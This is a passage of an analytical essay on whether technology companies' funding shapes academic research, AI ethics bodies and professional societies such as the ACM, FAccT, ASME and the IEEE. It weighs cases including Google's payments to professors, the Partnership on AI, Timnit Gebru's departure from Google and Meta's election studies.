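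Professors' emails are better evidence. Mullins and Nicas (2017) obtained thousands of pages of them through public-records requests for *Paying Professors*, their *Wall Street Journal* investigation. They found that Google had paid stipends of $5,000 to $400,000, and that some researchers had sent Google their papers before publication and let it suggest changes. Using the campaign's data, they counted about 100 papers that Google had funded since 2009 and another 100 or so by authors whose think tanks or research centres took money from Google and other technology firms, for a total well short of 330.

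*Google Reportedly Paid Professors For Favorable Policy Papers* (Vanian, 2017) reports that Daniel Sokol of the University of Florida asked Google for "$5,000, like last time" for his work on an online conference that Google backed. He had also written a paper arguing that Google's handling of user data was legal, without saying that Google was a client of the law firm where he worked part-time. Sokol told the *Journal* that he should have disclosed the sponsorship and had now done so.

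Daniel Crane of the University of Michigan argued in a paper against antitrust regulation of search engines, a conclusion that suited Google, but he turned down the company's money because "it does get in the way of objective academic research". If he had accepted it, readers could not have told from the paper alone whether the money had influenced his conclusion.

In *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, Google said that many academics already shared its support for an open internet, and that it helped them do more research and "raise awareness of their ideas". Google meant this as a defence, but it is close to a definition of selection by funders. Google also said that it expected and required grantees to disclose its funding, but Mullins and Nicas found that in some funding letters it wrote only that it would "appreciate receiving attribution".

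### The scholars' objections and Oracle's money

Dozens of scholars objected to being included in the database. Two of them, the law professors Annemarie Bridy and Aaron Perzanowski (2017), in *Academics on Google's payroll?*, accused the project of defining "Google-funded" so loosely that it included people who had never received any of the company's money. Bridy was an unpaid affiliate of a Stanford centre that took money from Google. Perzanowski had written papers with a colleague whose law clinic received money from a court-approved class-action settlement with Google. Other scholars were in the database because they had held small summer stipends as graduate students.

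The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* answered scholars' objections one by one. The project removed Bridy's papers and corrected two entries that had wrongly accused authors of failing to disclose Google's support. It pointed out that it had listed Perzanowski's co-author, not Perzanowski, as the funded party. It refused to drop the former stipend holders, arguing that Google pays for such fellowships to influence future academics.

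The hardest case was Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford professor who had written at least seven studies in favour of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Google had long supported that policy and had given her centre $2 million. Stanford said the law school, not the centre, paid her salary and research costs. The project replied that "money is fungible", since a gift to one budget frees money in another. This is a fair reason to disclose the gift, but it is weak evidence of influence, because by the same reasoning almost everyone at a rich university is funded by all its donors.

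Google also attacked the campaign's own funding, since the group would not name its donors. The only publicly known donor was Oracle, which was fighting Google in court over the Java programming language. A year earlier, *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* (Roberts, 2016) had quoted an Oracle executive confirming that the company was "absolutely a contributor (one of many)" to the project. After the report came out, an Oracle spokesperson told Vanian that the company had nothing to do with the report. The Campaign for Accountability (2017) accused Google of deflecting blame. Bloomberg's *Oracle funding dark money group Internet Accountability Project to fight big tech* later reported that Oracle had given between $25,000 and $99,999 in a year to a second such group, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher privacy and antitrust rules.

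A rival's funding is a good reason to check the database, and the scholars who checked it found errors. The funding has no bearing on the emails, which came from the professors' own accounts. It also doesn't excuse the campaign's secrecy about its funders, which was embarrassing because the group criticised others for not disclosing theirs.

Google's best point was that many academics on the list had criticised it heavily, and it linked to three who had opposed it on antitrust, net neutrality and privacy. The project had acknowledged that some of the papers criticised Google, but said the overwhelming majority supported the company's positions. So a grant did not reliably lead to agreement. To show that criticism carried no penalty, Google would also have needed evidence that its critics were as likely as its supporters to receive another grant.

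### "Ethical AI" at the MIT Media Lab

The second dispute concerns the whole field of AI ethics. Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics in the group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and left in August 2019 after Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December, in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted talk of "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on what they could sell. For example, if companies could present face recognition as a problem of biased software, they could offer to fix the software while legislators dropped the idea of a ban. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, discusses the same strategy, commonly called "ethics-washing".

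Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and which the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would expand the use of algorithms in deciding whether to jail people before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such algorithms outright. They complained that the draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve, and urged Ito to leave the Partnership.

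Ito stayed, but he privately agreed with much of the criticism. "They water down stuff we try to say," he wrote about the Partnership in an email to David Siegel, a hedge-fund billionaire whom he regarded as a potential funder. He also met with Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair and a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, and they discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Ito's email is more credible because it went against his own interests, as he had raised money and built a reputation on AI ethics. It also shows that he understood the problem, so Sinclair's remark doesn't fit him. Ochigame thought such frankness was more calculated, and that friendly criticism helped Ito win executives' trust and money. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment.

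The Partnership on AI's published position is the nearest thing to a reply to Ochigame's article, although it came out eight months earlier. *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019) advised policymakers either to avoid such tools altogether in decisions to jail people or to find ways of meeting ten requirements first. Logan Koepke, an analyst at the policy group Upturn, said he knew of no American jurisdiction that was close to meeting them, so in practice the advice was not to use the tools for now. Ochigame's article mentions the requirements and one concession to critics, but not the advice to avoid the tools.

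Industry's presence may still have softened the result. On *Peter Eckersley's homepage*, Eckersley recalls that he helped convene a group from technology companies and civil society, which agreed on the requirements but not on whether such tools could ever be appropriate. A body that includes companies and their critics will tend to publish what both can accept, even if no company demands a change. Outsiders can't see who objected to what, because the Partnership forbids members to attribute views to one another. According to Quartz's *Major tech companies want to remain anonymous while criticizing the automation*, Microsoft was the only large company to support the report publicly.

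Ochigame also argued that the tough wording was weak evidence of the Partnership's independence. None of its main companies sold tools for pretrial decisions, so opposing those tools did not threaten their business. A recommendation against face recognition, which several of the companies did sell, would be a much better test. The human rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in 2020, saying in a letter that Green quotes that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

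### Who paid for AI ethics, and what they paid for

Ochigame claims more broadly that most well-funded work on ethical AI served the companies' wish to adjust their technology rather than restrict it. The article gives no count to support this, but an evaluation of the fund that Ito helped run offers a partial check. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran the fund together, and it raised $26 million, according to Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022). Luminate, an organisation founded by the group of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, gave $10 million, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft board member, gave another $10 million. The rest came from the Knight and Hewlett foundations.

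Most of the money came from technology wealth rather than from technology companies. Ochigame used this point against Ito in 2018, arguing that someone with tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individuals could risk taking a bold position.

The fund gave about 62 per cent of its grants by value to its two hosts. Most of the rest went to groups already known to the hosts and the fund's director, who had led Google's public policy work on AI. University researchers received 80 per cent of the money and advocacy groups 5 per cent. A fund run by people with different contacts might have chosen differently, though nobody has shown that Google or Microsoft influenced the choices.

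Some of the money went to groups that worked against the companies' interests. One grantee, the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, campaigned against government use of face surveillance, and the evaluation links its work to a ban in the state. Ochigame reports that Microsoft was meanwhile lobbying for milder rules on the technology in Washington State. A member of Microsoft's board had helped to pay for a campaign for the kind of restriction the company was lobbying to avoid. Another grantee, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worked on a New York City law on public oversight of police surveillance technology.

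The evaluation also has a conflict of interest, because it was commissioned by the Miami Foundation, which managed the fund's money. Much of the evidence of impact came from grantees describing their own success. However, a ban on face surveillance and the grant are both matters of public record. In another example, The Intercept published Ochigame's attack on a fund that Omidyar had helped pay for, although Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as the article discloses.

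One grantee's history suggests that company ties can follow a research agenda instead of creating it. Gordon Pennycook's team at the University of Regina studied why people believe and share false news, with the fund's support. By late 2021 it reported active collaborations with Google on ways to counter misinformation. If the Google work followed the research, as the team's account implies, Google was choosing a line of study that already existed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a surplus of misinformation papers. If companies produced that surplus by selecting researchers who already worked on the topic, rather than by changing what researchers studied, one would expect the research to come before the company ties, as it seems to have here.

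### Facebook's institute in Munich and a paper from Oxford

In January 2019 Facebook, now Meta, gave $7.5 million to create an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Ochigame lists the gift among several company initiatives of the time, but does not describe its terms or the institute's work. A founding gift creates a stronger dependence than an ordinary grant, because the institute would not exist without it. It also lets a company help decide whether a university studies AI ethics at all, which is a form of agenda steering.

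The gift alone does not show that Facebook influenced any conclusion. That would take evidence about who could appoint the director or end the payments, and about whether the institute's scholars treated the company's products more gently than similar products from other companies. Scholars who never wrote about the company would show no such leniency, so their choice of subjects would matter as much as their conclusions.

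Critics sometimes suggest influence without showing that the funder shaped the work or benefited from its conclusion. In a student column for Stanford Politics, Matthew Frank cites a 2017 paper in which researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute argued that European law gave people no right to an explanation of decisions that machines make about them. Google had funded the team. Frank reports that other researchers disputed the paper and warned that the grant may have affected its impartiality. He gives no evidence that Google saw or shaped the paper. It is also unclear whether the conclusion suited Google, since the lack of such a right is a good argument for adding one.

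### Timnit Gebru and a salary that did depend on the company

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru is the closest fit to Sinclair's remark, because she was an employee. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper warning that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, harm the environment and absorb prejudices from text on the internet. Google was building these models into its products.

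Google's managers told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on large language models or remove its Google employees' names. They said it ignored relevant research, including work on making the models more efficient. Gebru objected and set out conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* carried an article whose headline accused Google of trying to silence her. The paper came out in 2021, and the conference that published it suspended Google's sponsorship.

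Neither side disputes that Google intervened to keep its employees' names off a paper critical of a technology it was developing. Whether the paper was good enough is open to argument, and employers commonly review their staff's work before publication. A company might not intervene in the same way with a professor, whom it cannot dismiss, but grantees who read about the affair could still infer what Google would like to see in their next paper.

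Gebru's salary did not stop her from understanding the problem, so her case is about the consequences of speaking up. Some colleagues who stayed may have seen the same risks and kept quiet, and others may have found it more comfortable to decide that the risks were small.

### Meta's election studies and control of access

A company can also control research without paying the researchers. Meta agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters in the 2020 American presidential election. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the text of the papers, but Meta's staff worked alongside them and handled the raw data. In one experiment, the team replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. This changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes over about three months.

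Michael Wagner, a political communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, independently observed the project. In "Independence by permission" (*Science*, 2023), he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the arrangement should be a model for others. The academics could decide what to conclude, but they depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and which questions the data could answer.

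Wagner's distinction explains how honest scholars can write accurate papers within limits a company has set. Refusing pay protected the academics from the pressure Sinclair described, but it did not help them find out about data they did not know to ask for.

Permission for outside research can also lapse. In 2018 Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey publicly praised the research group CivilServant, and Twitter allowed an independent evaluation of its harassment policies, according to Etulain and colleagues. Green quotes an outside researcher's impression, after a Twitter effort against harassment stalled, that the company cared more about fending off critics than about stopping the abuse. This may have been the same effort.

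Researchers who avoid such arrangements have to do without the companies' help. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed its members, who do not take money from Big Tech, and reported the results in *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* in October 2026. Of the AI researchers surveyed, 72 per cent called a lack of transparency from AI developers a major barrier to their work. They said that outsiders, sometimes even governments that use AI systems, cannot inspect the parts that make the decisions. Of the researchers surveyed, 55 per cent said that their personal safety environment was getting worse, and the coalition said that large AI companies had served aggressive subpoenas on small non-profits.

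The coalition campaigns for access to data, and people who have struggled to get it have more reason to join. The 72 per cent is therefore probably higher than it would be among all researchers who study AI. It also measures what researchers find difficult, not how often companies have refused them. But company funding cannot have influenced these researchers, and most of them still think that companies limit what they can find out.

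The coalition also says that research funding is moving away from present harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation, and towards speculative long-term threats. It attributes this partly to US government cuts and partly to the growing share of funders with close ties to Silicon Valley. That would be agenda steering on a large scale, but the coalition's announcement gives no figures for the shift, and its members have a stake in funding for the subjects they study.

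### Interference, influence or association?

The Gebru affair is the only case with proof that a company interfered with a particular paper. Google acknowledged the intervention and defended its reasons. Meta's control over access to its election data is equally well established, but nobody has shown that Meta used that control to change a result, and Wagner trusted the findings.

The evidence makes it plausible that Google influenced the policy papers it funded and that companies influenced the Partnership on AI. Google saw some drafts before publication and suggested changes, so comparing those drafts with the published versions could settle whether its suggestions altered the arguments. Ito's complaint that the Partnership diluted criticism is credible, but the group's final advice on pretrial algorithms was fairly strict. Minutes of its discussions might show whether companies resisted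 stricter wording or members simply disagreed.

The evidence that critics have offered on Facebook's gift to Munich, the Oxford paper and most entries in the Google database shows a link to company funding but not that the funding had any influence. For many authors in the database, the link is weak, consisting of a co-author's grant or a student stipend from years before. An investigator with limited time would learn more from the hundred or so papers that Google paid for directly, starting with those whose authors had sent Google a draft.

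## Do computing and engineering societies go easy on companies that fund them?

Technology companies pay for professional societies' prizes and conferences and employ many of the members who run the societies. In 2022 Moshe Vardi complained in the ACM's magazine that the society hardly discussed these ties.

### Vardi's charge of silence

In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, Vardi applied the public-good standard in the ACM's Code of Ethics to "surveillance capitalism", the business of collecting personal data for profit, chiefly to target advertising. He accepted that it was legal but thought it extremely difficult to argue that it supported the public good. The ACM had begun asking award nominators to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, their candidates had not violated the code. Yet Google funded the $1 million prize for the Turing Award, the ACM's highest honour. Apart from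 one conference on fairness, Vardi had seen "practically no serious discussion" among ACM members of the society's relationship with such companies. Google was still funding the prize in 2025 (ACM, 2025).

Vardi accused the ACM of silence, not of saying anything false about Google or softening a statement to please it. Some evidence fits his complaint. ACM leaders have replied in print to a member who attacked the society's large reserves and to a later column by Vardi about open-access publishing, but none of the recent officers' columns listed by Communications of the ACM mentions company funding in its title. This evidence is weak, because officers may discuss the subject in meetings. The ACM also did not silence Vardi, since its magazine printed this column and his harsher one in 2025.

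The ACM may say little about Google simply because it mostly runs journals and conferences and says little about anything outside them. Computational Complexity's *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026) quotes Jim Larus, the magazine's editor-in-chief, as saying that the ACM has turned from a professional society into a professional publisher. The blog post adds that the ACM has no annual meeting for its whole community.

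### How the ACM takes a position

The ACM has about 103,000 members and a 16-member governing council, according to *New role* (Crick, 2026). Tom Crick became the society's secretary/treasurer in July 2026. The new president, Elisa Bertino, works at Purdue University, and the vice president, Rashmi Mohan, works at the software company Splunk. Professional members elect the officers and several other council members, but students cannot vote.

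The council adopted the current Code of Ethics in 2018. Statements about particular laws or technologies usually come from the ACM's technology policy committees, such as those for the United States and Europe. These committees are made up of volunteers and speak only for themselves, so one can call for strict limits on a technology while the ACM as a whole takes no position.

Volunteers who help run professional societies bring their employers' interests with them. *FY’2024 Draft Annual Report of the Publications Board* (Hall and Srivastava, 2024) lists 19 people who served on the board that oversees the ACM's publishing. One worked at Google Research, and Divesh Srivastava, a co-chair, worked at AT&T. Vinton Cerf was a Google executive when he became the ACM's president in 2012. He was still on the council as past president in November 2014, when Google took over the whole cost of the Turing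 Award and the prize rose from $250,000 to $1 million. Google had previously shared the cost with Intel, and there is no public evidence that Cerf arranged the increase.

According to the ACM's tax return for the year to June 2024, reproduced in Siviq's *Association for Computing Machinery Inc*, officers and council members sign a yearly declaration that they know of no conflicts of interest. The return lists all 16 voting council members as independent, which on this form means roughly that they receive no salary from the society and do no significant business with it. A Google employee can easily meet that definition, so the figure doesn't show whether members are independent of Google.

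Sinclair's word "salary" applies most literally to the ACM's 83 employees, whom the society pays. None of them has a vote on the council, though they prepare much of its business. One of Vardi's columns in Communications of the ACM describes a three-way conflict between the interests of a society's members, its elected officials and its permanent staff.

### The share that comes from gifts

The ACM's revenue was $88.3 million in the year to June 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Association For Computing Machinery Inc*. Contributions made up $8.3 million, or 9.5 per cent. Government grants accounted for $111,809 of that, according to the return in Siviq, so companies, foundations and individuals gave about $8.2 million. Corporate gifts were therefore at most 9.3 per cent of revenue.

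Companies also pay for library subscriptions, advertising and their employees' conference fees, and the return does not show how much of that income comes from companies. Their total share of revenue must therefore be higher than their share of gifts, but outsiders cannot calculate it.

The return also combines publishing, conferences and membership fees. *ACM Profits Considered Harmful*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM by the ACM member William Bowman, lists them separately for the year to June 2019, when total revenue was $84 million.

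| Source of income | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | $39 million | 46% |
| Publishing | $22 million | 26% |
| Gifts | $8.7 million | 10% |
| Membership fees | $7.1 million | 8% |
| Investments | $4.1 million | 5% |
| Advertising | $1.3 million | 2% |

Contributions matter more to the ACM's surplus than to its revenue. *The ACM’s Reserves Enable Its Mission*, an article by the society's leaders in Communications of the ACM, says that conferences had historically produced as much as half of the annual surplus. The conference figures on the ACM's tax return don't show this, it explains, because sponsorships and donations appear elsewhere on the return. In the year to June 2024 the surplus was only $381,152, so without contributions the ACM would have lost about $8 million unless it had also cut the spending they funded.

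Some of those cuts would do little financial harm. If Google stopped funding the Turing Award, the ACM would lose income but would no longer have a $1 million prize to pay, so it would mainly lose prestige.

The conflict of interest is more awkward when the prize goes to the sponsor's own people. In March 2018 the ACM gave the award to John Hennessy and David Patterson for their work on processor design. Hennessy had just become chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Patterson worked at Google. Their main work dated from the 1980s, and few computer scientists would have questioned the choice. Google hires distinguished researchers, so even an impartial jury would sometimes choose one of its employees.

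### Donations, journals or jobs?

The ACM earns far more from publishing than from gifts, and most of its publishing money comes from universities. Hall and Srivastava report that by June 2024 more than 1,550 institutions had agreed to pay for their researchers to publish with the ACM. The society needed about $23 million a year from publishing. This gives it a reason to please authors and librarians, but that reason has little to do with whether it criticises Google.

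The publishing figures still help show how much losing donors would hurt the ACM. Its leaders expected that making its digital library free to read would cut subscription income by $6 million to $8 million in 2026 and by $25 million to $30 million over five years. The expected first-year loss is close to what all its donors give in a year. The ACM went ahead anyway, and in July 2025 its *The Blue Diamond* (2025) reaffirmed the plan.

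The ACM could therefore survive the loss of Google's money if its leaders thought the cause was worth it. It had $182 million in net assets in 2024, although its leaders say most of its operating funds are restricted to particular purposes. But researchers, who want people to read their papers, strongly supported the move to open access, while a campaign against targeted advertising would divide the members.

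Members' jobs probably do the most to keep societies from criticizing companies. Vardi's *Big Tech, You Need Academia. Speak Up!* reports that in 2023, 870 (46 per cent) of the 1,883 people who earned doctorates from American computer science departments went into industry. If the ACM declared that targeted advertising violated its code of ethics, it would be accusing thousands of computing professionals, some of them its own members, of misconduct. Professors who want their students to find good jobs would also have a reason to avoid such a dispute. Officers need members' votes, so they could feel this pressure even if no company funded the ACM.

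Universities also want the companies as allies. Vardi wrote that 2025 column when the American government was planning deep cuts to research funding, and he asked the heads of the largest technology companies to speak up for universities. A few months earlier he had questioned whether it was ethical to work for such companies. The two positions are compatible, but a society hoping for the same help would have a reason to soften its criticism of them.

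Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these pressures affects what the ACM says. Researchers could survey members on whether they would support a statement against surveillance advertising, and compare the answers of those who work for the companies with the answers of those who do not. If even professors with no company ties opposed it, Vardi's colleagues might simply disagree with him.

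### The fairness conference and its sponsors

Vardi's exception was the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where researchers present work on subjects such as biased algorithms. FAccT began in 2018 and took company sponsorship from early on. After Timnit Gebru's disputed departure from Google, and Google's dismissal of her colleague Margaret Mitchell, the conference suspended Google's sponsorship, saying that having the company as a sponsor in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community".

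The conference's executive committee then commissioned a review of its sponsorship policy. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) includes the accounts for the 2022 conference, in far more detail than most conferences give. Sponsors contributed $365,000, nearly half the cost of the event. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and the foundation-like organisation Luminate gave $75,000 each. The conference received 71 per cent of its sponsorship, and so about a third of its total income, from companies.

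The 2022 decisions also show how hard it is to boycott a large company. The steering committee rejected Google and Meta as sponsors, but one of the four largest donors was DeepMind, which, like Google, belongs to Alphabet. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the process might reject only companies recently in the news and accept others with similar conduct.

Registration fees brought in $187,000 in 2022. Barocas and Hildebrandt put the cost of the essentials at $386,500, which would leave a shortfall of nearly $200,000 without sponsors. But the items they name (the venue, streaming, the online platform, event management and the ACM's fee) add up to $336,500. Their total seems to include another $50,000 for invited speakers, so the shortfall on the essentials was nearer $150,000. A one-off $223,000 from the ACM that year would have covered it. The conference could have gone ahead without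 sponsors, but it would have had to cut much of its other spending, such as the $190,000 for travel support and accessibility grants.

Barocas and Hildebrandt argued for taking the money, saying that sponsorship works like a tax on companies that contribute to the problems the conference studies. They considered foundations an imperfect alternative, since many get their money from industry fortunes and invest in the same companies. An academic conference that turned to foundations might also divert money from campaign groups that cannot get it elsewhere. The review warned, however, that sponsorship could steer the research agenda, lend the sponsors respectability, put some people off attending and make it hard to refuse a sponsor's demands.

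Of the 72 members of the steering committee, which voted on sponsors, 18 had links to companies that often sponsor conferences, including seven with links to Microsoft. Solon Barocas worked at Microsoft Research, and the review describes him as having a conflict of interest. The review nonetheless recommended a limit of two steering committee members per organisation, a modest example of testimony against interest, since the limit would have left Microsoft with five fewer places.

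Some of the recommendations have become rules. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or prizes, and they pay into a common fund at levels from $10,000 to $75,000. The policy states that accepting money does not imply endorsement of a sponsor. Committee members have a week to object to a proposed sponsor, and two objections trigger a vote. The review also recommended barring members with ties to a sponsor or its competitors from voting, but the published approval procedure has no such rule. Another recommendation was to put the budget online, but the organisers instead share it at a meeting and on the conference's Slack channel.

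A sponsors page on FAccT's website, last updated in June 2025, lists only the ACM, which organises the conference. If that list is complete, the conference had no company sponsors at that time.

FAccT's organisers turned away two of the world's largest technology companies while depending on others for a third of their income, which is evidence that societies do not always indulge their funders. But fairness researchers probably care more about such ties than most ACM members do, and Gebru was a prominent member of their field, so FAccT's example is not a good reason to expect the same of a database conference.

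### What sponsors buy at larger conferences

In Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, Klaudia Jaźwińska examined sponsorship data for the 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021, six of them run by the ACM. She found that Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind were among the ten companies that sponsored the most conferences. The US National Science Foundation was the only leading sponsor that wasn't a company, and it typically gave $15,000 to $25,000 at a time.

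Top conference sponsors often gave more than $50,000. At the ACM's 2021 conference on human-computer interaction, CHI, a sponsor at that level could receive 34 benefits, and sponsors of such conferences can get private meeting rooms and lists of attendees interested in jobs. Prices vary widely, and ACL 2026 (2026), the sponsorship brochure for the Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences, offers sponsorship of the association's European meeting for $2,000 to $15,000. The association's main conference lists Alibaba Cloud, Meta, Apple and Baidu among its 2026 sponsors, and ACL 2026 thanks its sponsors, without whom the conference "could not take place".

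In a comment on Jaźwińska's article, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that she had offered no evidence that companies control research. He said every conference he had worked on covered its core costs from registration fees and spent industry money on extras such as student travel, so it could survive if sponsors left. At FAccT in 2022, however, fees covered little more than half of the essential costs. ACL's thank-you note to sponsors is also evidence against his view, though such notes tend to be generous.

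Another commenter argued that companies sponsor conferences mainly to recruit, and that they spend far more on hiring researchers than on sponsorship. This is plausible and makes sponsorship seem less sinister. But it also supports the view that jobs matter more than gifts, because sponsorship helps companies meet students who will soon decide whether to work for them.

### When volunteers' employers bent a ruling

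The clearest evidence that companies can sway a society's judgment comes from a mechanical engineering dispute that involved no donation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code, which 46 U.S. states had written into law by the time of the dispute. Volunteers, many of them from industry, interpret the code.

In the early 1970s McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, was winning customers with a version that had a time delay. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of ASME's boiler code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay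 met the code.

ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who prepared the reply himself. It went out on ASME's authority and suggested that such a device might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. Hydrolevel sued, and in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law. ASME had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it, but it had let its volunteers speak with its authority.

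Sinclair's remark does not describe James and Hardin, who knew what they were doing. The case does show that a rule against corporate gifts would not be enough to protect a society, because the influence came through people who were already on the committee. The influence also came to light only because the ruling had an obvious victim with a reason to sue. If a society's volunteers quietly kept it from discussing surveillance advertising, no single competitor would lose enough to sue.

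### Prizes and patents at the IEEE

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest engineering society, also accepts company funding for its prizes. IBM has sponsored its John von Neumann Medal and Qualcomm its Richard W. Hamming Medal. The IEEE's code of ethics, like the ACM's, puts the public first. In 2019 the IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations on AI, including that people should have control over their personal data. That principle is uncomfortable for the advertising business, but it names no company and is not binding.

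The IEEE's patent rules are a tougher test. The society sets technical standards such as Wi-Fi, and companies that own patents on the technology in a standard can charge every manufacturer that uses it. In 2015 the IEEE adopted rules that limited what those companies could demand. It did so even though Qualcomm, which earns much of its profit from patents and sponsored an IEEE medal, opposed the change.

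Manufacturers that pay to use patents wanted the change, so the IEEE was not defying industry as a whole. Qualcomm and other patent owners then refused to promise licences on the new terms, and in 2022 the IEEE agreed to soften the rules. Their patents gave these companies far more leverage than sponsoring a medal could. In such disputes, a society may have to choose between two groups of companies, and counting its sponsors would not predict which group wins.

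### Criticising the funder's plans

Ochigame had suggested testing the Partnership on AI by whether it would oppose a product that its funders sell, and the same test suits the ACM. In June 2020 the ACM's US Technology Policy Committee opposed one such product, facial recognition. It concluded that the technology was not yet reliable enough for safe and fair use without safeguards, and called for governments and private companies to suspend it immediately wherever it could foreseeably harm people's established rights.

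The timing makes this less impressive. The statement came out on 30 June, about three weeks after IBM had said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon and Microsoft had announced limits on sales to the police. The committee went further than Amazon and Microsoft by including private uses, but the companies had already moved in the same direction. Google, the ACM's best-known donor, did not sell a general-purpose facial recognition service. The statement is good evidence that the ACM's structure lets a committee criticise an industry, but weaker evidence that a committee would do so when a major donor had a lot to lose.

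The American Physical Society (APS) faced a similar test with a different funder, the US government. American physics depended heavily on government money, much of it from the defence and energy departments. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. The APS set up a group to study lasers and other directed-energy weapons, and several of the group's members worked at military or weapons laboratories.

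The group's 1987 report found that the candidate weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence. Even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether they could work. The office in charge of SDI thought the report too pessimistic.

Physicists therefore criticised a programme that offered many of them money. But few of them depended on that particular programme, and some feared that it would take funds from other research. The group also considered only whether the weapons could work, not whether the country should want them. Its members could check one another's calculations of a laser's power, so a financial stake was less likely to affect the answer. The ACM would find it harder to reach such a firm conclusion about the ethics of targeted advertising,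 because its members disagree about values as well as facts.

### Parnas and the colleagues who stayed

SDI also divided computer scientists. In 1985 the programme's office invited David Parnas, a leading expert on software design, to join a panel on the computing that missile defence would need, for $1,000 a day. Parnas had worked with the US Navy for years and had no objection to defence research, but he resigned within weeks and explained why in a series of short essays. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software, because it would have to work the first time, against an enemy whose tactics nobody could predict, and engineers could never test it under real conditions. The ACM's magazine reprinted the essays that December.

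In a later essay, Parnas wrote about colleagues who took the programme's money. Few of them defended its goal when he challenged them. They said that the government would spend the money anyway and that it would pay for useful research. If he reported them fairly, they understood the problem despite their income and found a reason to carry on, which Sinclair's remark does not cover.

Parnas is a strong example of testimony against interest because he gave up a fee to say what he thought. But he kept his university post, so he risked much less than an employee would have. The rest of the panel, who kept their fees, reported that the software was feasible if the designers avoided a tightly centralised system. Neither their fees nor his resignation shows who was right.

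### Mathematicians and the AI companies

Mathematicians have recently been much blunter about technology companies than the ACM has. In the Leiden Declaration, published in 2026, they tell policymakers "Don't believe the hype" about AI. According to The Next Web, they warn that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and call for more public oversight and for publicly funded computing as an alternative to the companies' systems. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that the International Mathematical Union, the field's world body, endorsed the declaration. The declaration's *Signatories* list has 4,440 names.

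On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that the companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

One of the signatories, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, has worked closely with the companies. In 2025 he published a paper with researchers at Google DeepMind, which would count as a disclosable tie under the rules Bak-Coleman and colleagues applied to social media research. In May 2026 OpenAI released a video in which he praised its products' potential to support research, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). The article quotes a complaint that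 this was "not healthy", though it also calls Tao very generous. Four months later he signed a criticism of how the companies use mathematics, so his ties to them evidently did not stop him from criticizing them publicly.

Nobody seems to have listed the financial ties of all 25, but some leading mathematical institutes take the companies' money. In October 2025 Google announced funding for an "AI for Math" programme at five research institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris. Both have Fields medallists among their professors, who therefore have an institutional link to Google even if they receive none of the money.

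Few mathematicians depend on AI companies for a living, so they are freer than many computer scientists to criticise those companies. But they have their own stake, because machines that solve famous problems may lower the value of the skill their reputations rest on. Joad's Mr. Banks said much the same of doctors. The medallists' concession that AI can solve major problems runs against this interest, so a suspicious reader has most reason to trust that part of their statement.

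## Do advocacy groups, AI evaluators and critics escape the same pressure?

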